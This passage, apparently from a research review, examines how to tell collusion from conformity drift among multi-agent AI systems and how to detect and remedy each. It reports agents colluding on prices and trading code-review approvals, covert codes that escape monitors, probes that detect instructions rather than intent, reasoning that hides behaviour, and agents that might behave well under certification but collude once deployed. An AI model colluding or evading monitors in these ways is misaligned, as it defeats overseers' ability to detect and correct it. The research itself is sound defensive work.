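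| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
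| Covert code and stated intention | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) when they agreed, 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) when they did not | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. When the seller stated its intention openly, the outsider reacted slightly to what the message meant, so the near-zero gap there was not simply due to the outsider ignoring everything.

A monitor that read only the scripted seller's messages flagged none of the 50 markets. One that read every seller's messages flagged nearly all of them, including nine of the ten "no collusion" markets, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors. Those nine may not all be false alarms, since "no collusion" means that nobody had told the sellers to collude, and a regulator would want to know about competitors discussing a price floor.

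Denamganaï describes the test as detecting the use of a private channel, not collusion itself. The test missed the sellers that shared a reward and sent neutral messages. It would also miss a code carried by the choice of what to say, because the paraphrase keeps the meaning. The colluders did not expect the test. Their code came from their instructions, so the experiment does not show that agents would invent one. All the results come from one model in one market.

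None of the five conditions involved drift, so how the test would treat it can only be inferred. In the code review, an outsider with the full transcript would have read the phrase "a known edge case" as often as the reviewer had. If drift works through that shared text, the reviewer and the outsider should respond similarly to a paraphrase, and the gap between them should be small. But two agents that work together for a long time may record a harmless shorthand in notes that the outsider never sees. The partner would then react more strongly to the wording than the outsider would, even without collusion. Denamganaï leaves such shorthand to future work, so for now it has to be ruled out before a large gap in a test of long-standing partners can be attributed to collusion.

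### What collusion probes detect

An operator who can access a model's internals can also try probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes can detect collusion. In its main task, four agents discuss a case as a committee and vote between two options. In some runs, a few agents have secret instructions to steer the vote and a private channel for planning. In the other runs, no agent has secret instructions or a private channel. The probes separated the two kinds of run perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

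In that benchmark, every colluder had been told to collude, and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. The refusers' prompts contained one extra note saying that they had decided not to take part.

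Mohsin and Rahman reused the committee cases with groups of three to eight agents, mostly running on Qwen3-14B. The agents talked for four rounds before voting. Colluders tried to push through an option the evidence did not support, and succeeded in 412 of 1,000 attempts. In a second task, the agents formed a board that reviewed code changes, each with a hidden flaw, and the colluders tried to get the change approved.

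| Comparison | How the probe learned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | Published method: colluders against ordinary honest agents | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers | Colluders against honest agents, including refusers | 1.00 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | Colluders against honest agents, including refusers | 0.61 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | Agents that freely joined against agents that freely refused | 0.73 |
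| Agents with a collusive goal in their weights and agents with honest training | Colluders against honest agents, including refusers | 0.995 |

The published method could not distinguish colluders from refusers. Adding refusers to the training examples seemed to solve the problem, but the new probe might have been detecting the instruction to collude without an accompanying note of refusal. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the instruction and the private conversation, gave the model the same messages again, and recorded its activations. With only the agents' own words left to distinguish the two groups, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

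The drop was smaller in three further tests. With the instruction deleted, the AUROC was 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with the larger Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Part of the drop might have occurred because the deletion left the probe with text unlike its training data. Another comparison, which required no deletion, used runs in which colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of those runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which colluders acted and 5% of the refusers' runs.

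Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a probe could detect the decision to collude separately from the instruction to collude. They gave every agent the instruction but told them that joining was optional, so a probe trained on their choices could not rely on the instruction. The probe separated joiners from refusers in new cases with an AUROC of 0.98. It scored 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction removed. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision, but the probe also tended to flag honest agents that coordinated in private. It may partly detect that an agent has agreed to something, whether or not that involves collusion.

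In the last test, which used no instruction, Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on the replies of colluders that had acted, with their instructions removed, and another on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated. In a pilot on cases neither copy had seen, the first voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time and the second never did. In the main run, the probe separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the option.

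This result shows that the probe can respond to more than an instruction. But the first copy had learned from colluders' prose, and the probe may have been detecting a trace of that training. The probe's alarm threshold also did not carry over. It was meant to give 1% false alarms but flagged 21% of the runs with honestly trained agents.

Mohsin and Rahman think these probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused. If so, a reviewer that has merely drifted should not trigger them, because it has no such goal. Results are much weaker for collusion that nobody instructed. Rose and colleagues applied their methods to pairs of agents that accepted each other's work when they could not verify it. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. On episodes from a similar experiment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple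 count of the words used scored 0.89 because those agents discussed the arrangement openly.

### Honest groups that look collusive

A probe learns whatever separates the examples it is given. If all the honest examples are ordinary conversations, it may learn to recognise secret instructions, private channels or even longer messages rather than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC was 0.54 when the honest agents were ones that had refused to collude.

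They also rebuilt the detection step of AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had coordinated honestly in private. It flagged 19% of agents with no extra instruction. An operator who tested it only on that last group would badly underestimate its false alarm rate in a system where agents have private instructions for legitimate reasons.

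Testing a detector after the vote can also inflate its results. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99 at that point, because successful collusion includes such votes by definition, but the rule can't be used before the vote. A detector meant to stop a bad decision needs testing before the decision, on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Comparisons with text monitors need similar care, because the probe's advantage comes largely from access to evidence that the public conversation does not contain. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used every agent's public position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

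In some of Mohsin and Rahman's honest groups, agents refuse to collude, coordinate privately, or openly state a preference for the colluders' option. In others, the chair tells everyone that costs favour that option. None of these groups shows drift alone. A suitable example would start with a real disagreement and end in a shared mistake through imitation or deference, without any instruction or reward for agreeing. The groups under cost pressure come closest, but the pressure comes from the chair rather than a peer.

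NARCBench has no such group among its honest examples either, and some of the additional episodes labelled as uninstructed collusion may be drift. Rose and colleagues' full definition of collusion requires that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication. Testing this requires reruns, so they use a looser definition under which agents collude if they communicate and then take the harmful action. A reviewer that talks to an author and drifts into approving a bad patch could meet this looser definition. Rose and colleagues say they do not yet know whether the agents in the additional episodes colluded deliberately or showed poor judgement.

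Researchers could build the missing examples with existing methods. They could run many reviews in which the agents have no shared reward and no private channel, and select those where the reviewer wrongly approved the patch. They could then use the no-peer control to identify the approvals that depended on the author's messages. If a detector flagged these reviews as often as it flagged colluders, it would be detecting agreement, and an operator could not tell from its alarms which failure had occurred.

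### When most alarms are false

Even when a detector passes such tests, most of its alarms can be false if collusion is rare. After Mohsin and Rahman added more honest examples to its training, the probe trained on free choices caught 45% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 100,000 episodes were collusive, the probe would catch 45 of them and also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest episodes. About 4% of its 1,044 alarms would be real.

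In general, if *r* is the share of collusive episodes that the detector catches, *f* its false-alarm rate and *p* the share of episodes that are collusive, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real more than catching more collusion does. The probe trained with refusers caught 86% of attempts, largely by recognising the instruction, and at that detection rate about 8% of alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the free-choice probe caught only 24% of attempts, but about 19% of its alarms would be real. If 1 episode in 20 were collusive, about 70% of alarms at the original setting would be real. No one has good figures for how common collusion is among deployed agents.

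Drift could add many more false alarms, since it is probably much more common than collusion. If 5% of the 100,000 episodes involve drift and the detector wrongly flags 20% of those, that adds 1,000 false alarms and lowers the share of alarms that are real to about 2%. The 20% is invented for illustration, because nobody has measured the rate.

An alarm can still be a useful reason to look further. If the operator followed each of the original 1,044 alarms with a rerun test that confirmed 80% of real cases and 5% of false ones, about 36 real and 50 false cases would remain, so roughly two in five would be real. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the probe and the rerun test both tended to mistake drift for collusion, a smaller share of the remaining cases would be real.

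### What stated reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, argues against relying on it to identify their motives. The researchers ran a two-seller market in which both sellers used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They measured profit gain, which is 0 when the sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly would. Sellers told only to maximise profit averaged 0.44.

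The researchers then changed how the sellers behaved without changing their instructions. They replayed rounds from earlier markets to estimate how each round affected later profits, and selected the 50 that raised profits most and the 50 that lowered them most. They used the model's activations while it reasoned in those rounds to derive a steering vector, a pattern they could add to its activations as it wrote. The profit gain was 0.013, almost perfect competition, at one extreme of steering and 0.781 at the other.

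The written reasoning barely reflected this change. When a model read it and estimated the probability that the seller was colluding, the average stayed between 32% and 34% at every strength of steering. The researchers repeated the check with seven different judges, none of which tracked the shift in behaviour. They conclude that regulators should certify pricing agents by their behaviour in representative markets, not by their stated intent.

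This is good evidence that a clean-looking explanation proves little, but it has limits. Steering is artificial and may weaken the usual connection between reasoning and action. The reasoning was also somewhat informative. A separate score, apparently for how far it favoured higher prices, rose with the steering (*r* = 0.77), and an explicit instruction to collude clearly changed what the sellers wrote.

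The judges may also have been right. The paper treats collusion as the only way to earn profits above the competitive level, but Tran and Yu found sellers that charged high prices and never punished a price cut. If steering made the sellers charge more without any threat of retaliation, then they were not colluding more under Harrington's definition, and there was no increase in collusion for the judges to find in their reasoning.

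An agent's reasoning can also suggest collusion that its actions don't show. Tran and Yu's sellers sometimes wrote about retaliation that they never carried out, and agents in *Colosseum* made plans that their actions did not advance. *Colosseum* suggests that such collusion on paper may occur because the agents coordinate badly, the plan is impossible, or a safeguard blocks it. In these cases, the stated plan is a sincere attempt that failed, which matters to an operator even though no harm followed.

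An agent's messages to its partner are usually better evidence of coordination than its private notes, because the partner can act on them. If the author in the code review had written to the reviewer, "Approve mine and I'll approve yours," the operator would have good reason to suspect a trade. The operator should then force a rejection of the author's code and see whether the author rejects the reviewer's code in return. Even without such a message, the operator should run the same test before ruling out a trade.

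All these tests become less reliable if the agents recognise them. The position paper warns that a pricing agent might compete during certification and collude once deployed, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. A replay of a real review with one detail changed should be harder to recognise than an invented scenario, but an agent may still notice a missing message or a sudden change in its partner.

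## Remedies for drift and remedies for collusion

The operator in the code-review example wants the reviewer agent to stop approving patches that crash. If the reviewer drifted, the operator has to change what the reviewer reads or what it must do before changing its verdict. If the author and reviewer trade approvals, the operator has to make the trade less rewarding or harder to keep up. None of the studies discussed here tried the same remedy on both failures. The drift experiments had no colluders, and the collusion experiments did not measure imitation. The claim that drift and collusion need different remedies is therefore an inference from how each one works.

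### Separating the speakers

Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing by making agents state their role before each message. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed the transcript instead. Their software records who wrote each message, then gives each agent a copy of the conversation with its own messages labeled "self" and the other agent's labeled "partner". The words and their order stay the same.

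They tested this on conversations between a client agent with an invented identity and a responder agent, using nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With an ordinary transcript, human raters found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. With separate copies, they found none. An AI judge still found echoing in 3% to 24% of the conversations with separate copies. By its count, echoing fell in eight of the nine pairings and rose slightly in the other. The judge and the human raters had roughly agreed about the ordinary transcripts, so their disagreement about the separate copies is hard to explain.

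Either set of figures supports the suspicion that some echoing happens because transcripts leave a model unsure who is speaking. But the clients wanted help and had no reason to oppose the responder, and a reviewer that knows which messages are its own can still accept a bad argument.

### Evidence before agreement

An operator might add a critic to stop a reviewer from giving in, but the critic can give in too. *Adversarial Review* proposes a procedure in which a main agent writes code, a reviewer assesses it, and a fresh critic checks the review. The reviewer and critic exchange comments until they agree or reach five rounds, and the main agent edits the code only after they finish. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

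On 105 programming problems, the main agent solved 77% with either no review or a single reviewer, 82% with three isolated reviewers and a meta-reviewer, and 87% with the reviewer and critic. The difference between the last two results is about five problems, which is weak evidence that cutting off all exchange between reviewers makes review less effective.

The reviewer and critic together did worse than a single reviewer on 100 real code changes from GitHub, with an F1 score of 0.457 against 0.495. F1 here measures how well a method's comments match those of the human reviewers, and both missed and unmatched comments lower the score. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic withdrew the objection.

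The researchers then changed only the prompts. A critic that disagreed now had to either cite code that contradicted the review or state that its concern lacked such proof. To answer a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The score rose to 0.533, compared with 0.503 for two independent reviewers. The researchers wrote these rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new code.

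Rules like these help against drift, because a confident tone is no longer enough to win an argument. They would do little to stop agents from trading approvals, because an agent that agrees doesn't have to cite anything. An operator worried about both failures could also require evidence for approvals, such as test output.

### Warning agents about their peers

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) told agents how sycophantic their peers were. In each discussion, a user gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether it was correct. After the first round, the models saw each other's one-word verdicts and could change their own. The researchers had already measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer, and turned the results into labels from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

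Showing these labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose during the discussion, whereas it fell without the labels. Influence shifted to the more reliable Qwen models from the two small Llama models, which had considerable influence when the labels were absent. The improvement was similar on 15 new subjects.

But the user was wrong every time, so an agent could get a perfect score by always rejecting the user's answer. The text explaining the labels included the phrase "the user's incorrect stance", which may have revealed this to the agents. Kasprova and colleagues report that labels based on real scores worked better than random ones, so the hint is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Repeating the experiment with some users who were right would show whether the labels improve judgement or just make agents more suspicious. The labels also describe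 deference to users, which may differ from deference to other agents. In code review, it would be more relevant to tell the reviewer how often an author had defended faulty patches.

Software can also adjust the agents' prompts as they talk. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, refined prompts based on the agents' interactions to reduce sycophancy. They report that this method was more accurate than single agents and other multi-agent methods on six reasoning benchmarks, using three models. They also found that sycophancy makes debates require more computation, because agents need more rounds to reach consensus.

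Automatic prompt revision can make collusion worse, though. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, it produced instructions that helped sellers coordinate their prices. The effect presumably depends on what the revision is meant to improve.

### When a group locks in

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a model from the physics of magnets to predict when a group will settle on an answer because its members copy each other. Each agent chooses between two options. The group's average lean, *m*, runs from −1 when all choose one option to 1 when all choose the other. Leaving out bias and chance, the lean changes from one round to the next according to

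*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh(*K* · *m*(*t*)), where *K* = λρ*N* / *T*

Here λ is how strongly each agent conforms, ρ is the share of the other agents it can see, *N* is the number of agents and *T* is how random their choices are. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A small lean fades if *K* is below 1 and grows if *K* is above 1.

Suppose ten agents all see each other, with λ = 0.2 and *T* = 1, so that *K* = 2. A lean of 0.1 grows to 0.94 in five rounds. If each agent sees only 40% of the others, *K* falls to 0.8, and the same lean shrinks to 0.03. In real groups of this size, the change from fading to growing is gradual, and any bias that the agents share pushes the lean in one direction.

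To test the model, Okawa varied the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. At low temperature, groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments turned an initial preference for American shares into a consensus within a round or two. They were less likely to settle into a consensus at higher temperatures.

Mixing models also weakened agreement. Okawa had groups of three agents choose between two options while varying how strongly each agent favoured one of them. The final lean ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in single-model groups, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The task had no right answer, so this result doesn't show that mixing models improves decisions. Two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging other models' answers, provide stronger evidence for variety. In both, groups whose agents ran at different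 temperatures were less biased and performed better than groups at a single temperature.

The model fits a review board better than it fits a pair of one author and one reviewer. It also treats all influence as pressure to conform, so it doesn't account for the corrections that agents miss out on when they see fewer of their peers.

### Rules with penalties

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* sorts measures people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who report it, monitoring, market design and governance. It proposes versions of each for AI agents but does not test them.

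Sanctions are meant to make collusion cost more than it earns. For example, truck makers that had run a cartel received fines of €2.93 billion from the European Commission in 2016. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, express the condition for deterrence as

*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that evidence triggers a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 and the chance of a sanction is 40%, the sanction has to cost at least 250.

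The researchers tested enforcement in a market where two firms each decided how much to make of two products. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing it, with each specialising in one product. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialisation and market shares with what competition would produce. They ran the market 90 times each with no rules, with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and with enforced rules. In the enforced version, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The firms read their status every round.

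| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, though GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under it. Enforcement lowered the score for every model and pairing, but it took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

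These results have two weaknesses. The program that issued the fines looked for the same signs that the researchers used to score collusion, so some firms may have learned to avoid the signs while still coordinating. Profits fell, but partly because of the fines themselves, so the fall doesn't show whether the firms stopped coordinating. The researchers also didn't test notices without fines. Cahyono found that GPT-6-Luna responded more to a message naming its violation than to the same penalty without an explanation, so the notices alone might have had a large effect here too.

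A sanction on an AI agent works only if it affects what the agent does next. For a fine to influence a language model, the model has to read about it or go through training that penalises the conduct. The operator also has to know which agent to penalise, and the agent has to keep a stable identity, because otherwise a developer could relaunch it with a small modification and a clean record. Heavy sanctions could also discourage agents from cooperating legitimately.

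### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Leniency programmes encourage colluders to report each other. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel to the European Commission. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for AI agents that control robots. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. The first member of a colluding group to report it before it does any damage receives the other members' deposits, as long as they then behave as the reporter predicted. Reports are anonymous, and an agent that makes a false one loses a separate deposit.

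Reporting pays only if the reward is at least as large as an agent's earnings from collusion. With *n* colluders and a deposit of *D* each, the reporter receives the other colluders' deposits, or (*n* − 1)*D*. If three colluders would each earn 1,500, a deposit of 750 is enough. Two colluders would need a deposit of 1,500, because the reporter collects only one deposit. Pairs such as an author and a reviewer therefore require the largest deposits.

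In simulations with ten agents, each task paid 100. Without deposits, every model tested always colluded. At temperature 0, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding when the deposit reached 1,000, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stopped when it reached 2,000, the pay for 20 tasks.

Removing other parts of the scheme weakened it. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%. Without the reward, ChatGPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53% to 67%, and DeepSeek still colluded 53% of the time at a deposit of 4,000.

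Liu and colleagues also tried the scheme on two robot arms competing for blocks, with a robot car that could get in their way. One arm offered the car a share of its profit to obstruct the other when the scheme was absent, but the agents declared they would not collude when it was in place. These declarations are weaker evidence than the change in behaviour, because an agent that wanted to avoid being reported would have reason to say it would not collude, whatever it intended.

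The scheme assumes that agents respond rationally to payoffs and that the manager is honest. An agent that shares its partner's goal may care more about that goal than about a deposit. An agent also has to recognise collusion to report it, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that agents that learned to collude through training may have no internal representation of collusion. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

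### Monitoring, market design and governance

To monitor agents, an operator needs complete records of what they wrote, did and stored in memory, and a baseline for honest behaviour. Copies of the same model can produce matching output without coordinating, so similarity alone is a poor warning sign. Random audits make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect a check, but the operator must still be able to interpret the findings.

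Market design can make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing until it is too late to respond. The European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they had not committed to, because rivals could use the announcements as signals. An operator of AI agents could similarly hide verdicts until every reviewer has submitted one, limit messages to the task, or change the agents' names and partners.

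These changes work only if they close the channels the agents use. Agents that cannot exchange messages may still signal through the timing or order of their actions. Restricting messages can also prevent useful cooperation and interfere with leniency by making it harder for a colluder to report its partner.

A team that tunes agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Regulators sometimes rotate staff because people who work closely with an industry can adopt its assumptions without realising it. That resembles drift more than collusion, so rotating AI reviewers might help with both failures. But some of the colluding agents in Cahyono's game kept accepting work after their partner changed, so a new partner does not always end an established arrangement.

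### When a remedy misses the cause

Reminding a colluding reviewer of its role gives it no new information and doesn't remove its reason to approve the patch. The written ban in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market had the same limitation. Instructions can still affect some models, since GPT-5-mini priced close to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it to avoid collusion.

A penalty has the opposite limitation. A reviewer that has come to see a crash as "a known edge case" no longer thinks the patch is faulty, so it may expect no penalty for approving it. Raising the stakes could increase deference, as evaluation did for most models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. A reward for reporting would also miss this reviewer, since it has no collusion to report.

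Mixing models may help more with drift than with collusion. Okawa's mixed groups agreed less strongly than groups running on one model. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market without rules, the average collusion score was 3.22 for pairs of different models and 2.98 for pairs of the same model. Keppo and colleagues found that sellers of different sizes colluded almost as much as sellers of equal size, although unequal patience or access to data lowered prices. Using different models doesn't change the profit from collusion, which would explain these results. But the experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

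Raising the temperature also affects drift and collusion differently. More randomness made Okawa's groups less likely to lock in, but it made collusion harder to deter in Liu and colleagues' simulations. At a temperature of 0.5, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell below 5% only when the deposit reached 2,500. At a temperature of 1, the collusion rates of all three models came close to zero only with deposits of 3,000 to 4,000. An operator who raised the temperature to stop drift could therefore weaken a deposit scheme, although nobody has tested the two together.

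### Where an operator can start

An operator who does not know why the reviewer approved a faulty patch can begin with measures that should help against both drift and collusion. This order is a judgement based on cost and on how each failure works, since none of these studies compared whole sequences of measures.

The operator should first make approval depend on a test that the agents can neither edit nor override. In the code-review example, a program would upload an empty file and block the patch if the patched code crashed. This works whether the reviewer drifted, did the author a favour or traded approvals. Writing the test takes time, however, and many faults, such as a confusing design, have no simple test.

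Next, the operator can label each speaker clearly and keep the reviewer's first verdict visible. Both changes take almost no effort and mainly address drift, but a visible first verdict also gives the operator a record of unexplained reversals. However, a reviewer may stick to a first verdict that was wrong.

The operator should also check whether the agents can follow their instructions, since Cahyono's agents rejected nearly all faulty work once they could send the complete logs their rule required. If several agents share the work, giving one of them responsibility for safety and the authority to change any file may help, as it did for Srinivasan and colleagues.

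Using a fresh reviewer takes more work because each patch needs a second review, so the operator might start with a sample of patches and all those where the first reviewer reversed its verdict. The fresh reviewer can read the request, the patch and the test results without seeing the conversation, and the operator can choose it at random from a pool so that the author cannot build a relationship with it. It may repeat an objection that the author has already answered, but the operator can avoid this by passing on the evidence from the conversation, such as the line of code that rejects empty files, without the rest of the discussion. If the fresh reviewer runs on the same model, it may also overlook the same faults.

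The operator can then remove the opportunity for a trade by making sure that no two agents review each other's work. Closing private channels and ending any reward for approvals would help too. These changes make scheduling harder and may stop agents from sharing useful information, but they don't require proof of collusion.

Penalties, deposits and rewards for reporting should wait until reruns of the review point to collusion, because they are harder to set up than remedies for drift and a false alarm would punish an agent that had only drifted. If the reruns point to drift, the operator can add rules about evidence, warnings about unreliable authors or a wider mix of models.

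Any measure that makes reviewers harder to influence can also make them harder to correct. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, strict conformity corrected more answers than it spoiled, so blocking it entirely would have left 54 fewer right answers. A milder measure, a prompt that encouraged independence, also reduced corrections slightly more than errors. Requiring new evidence for a change of verdict might preserve more corrections. To find out, the operator would have to count both the good patches that reviewers reject and the bad ones they approve.
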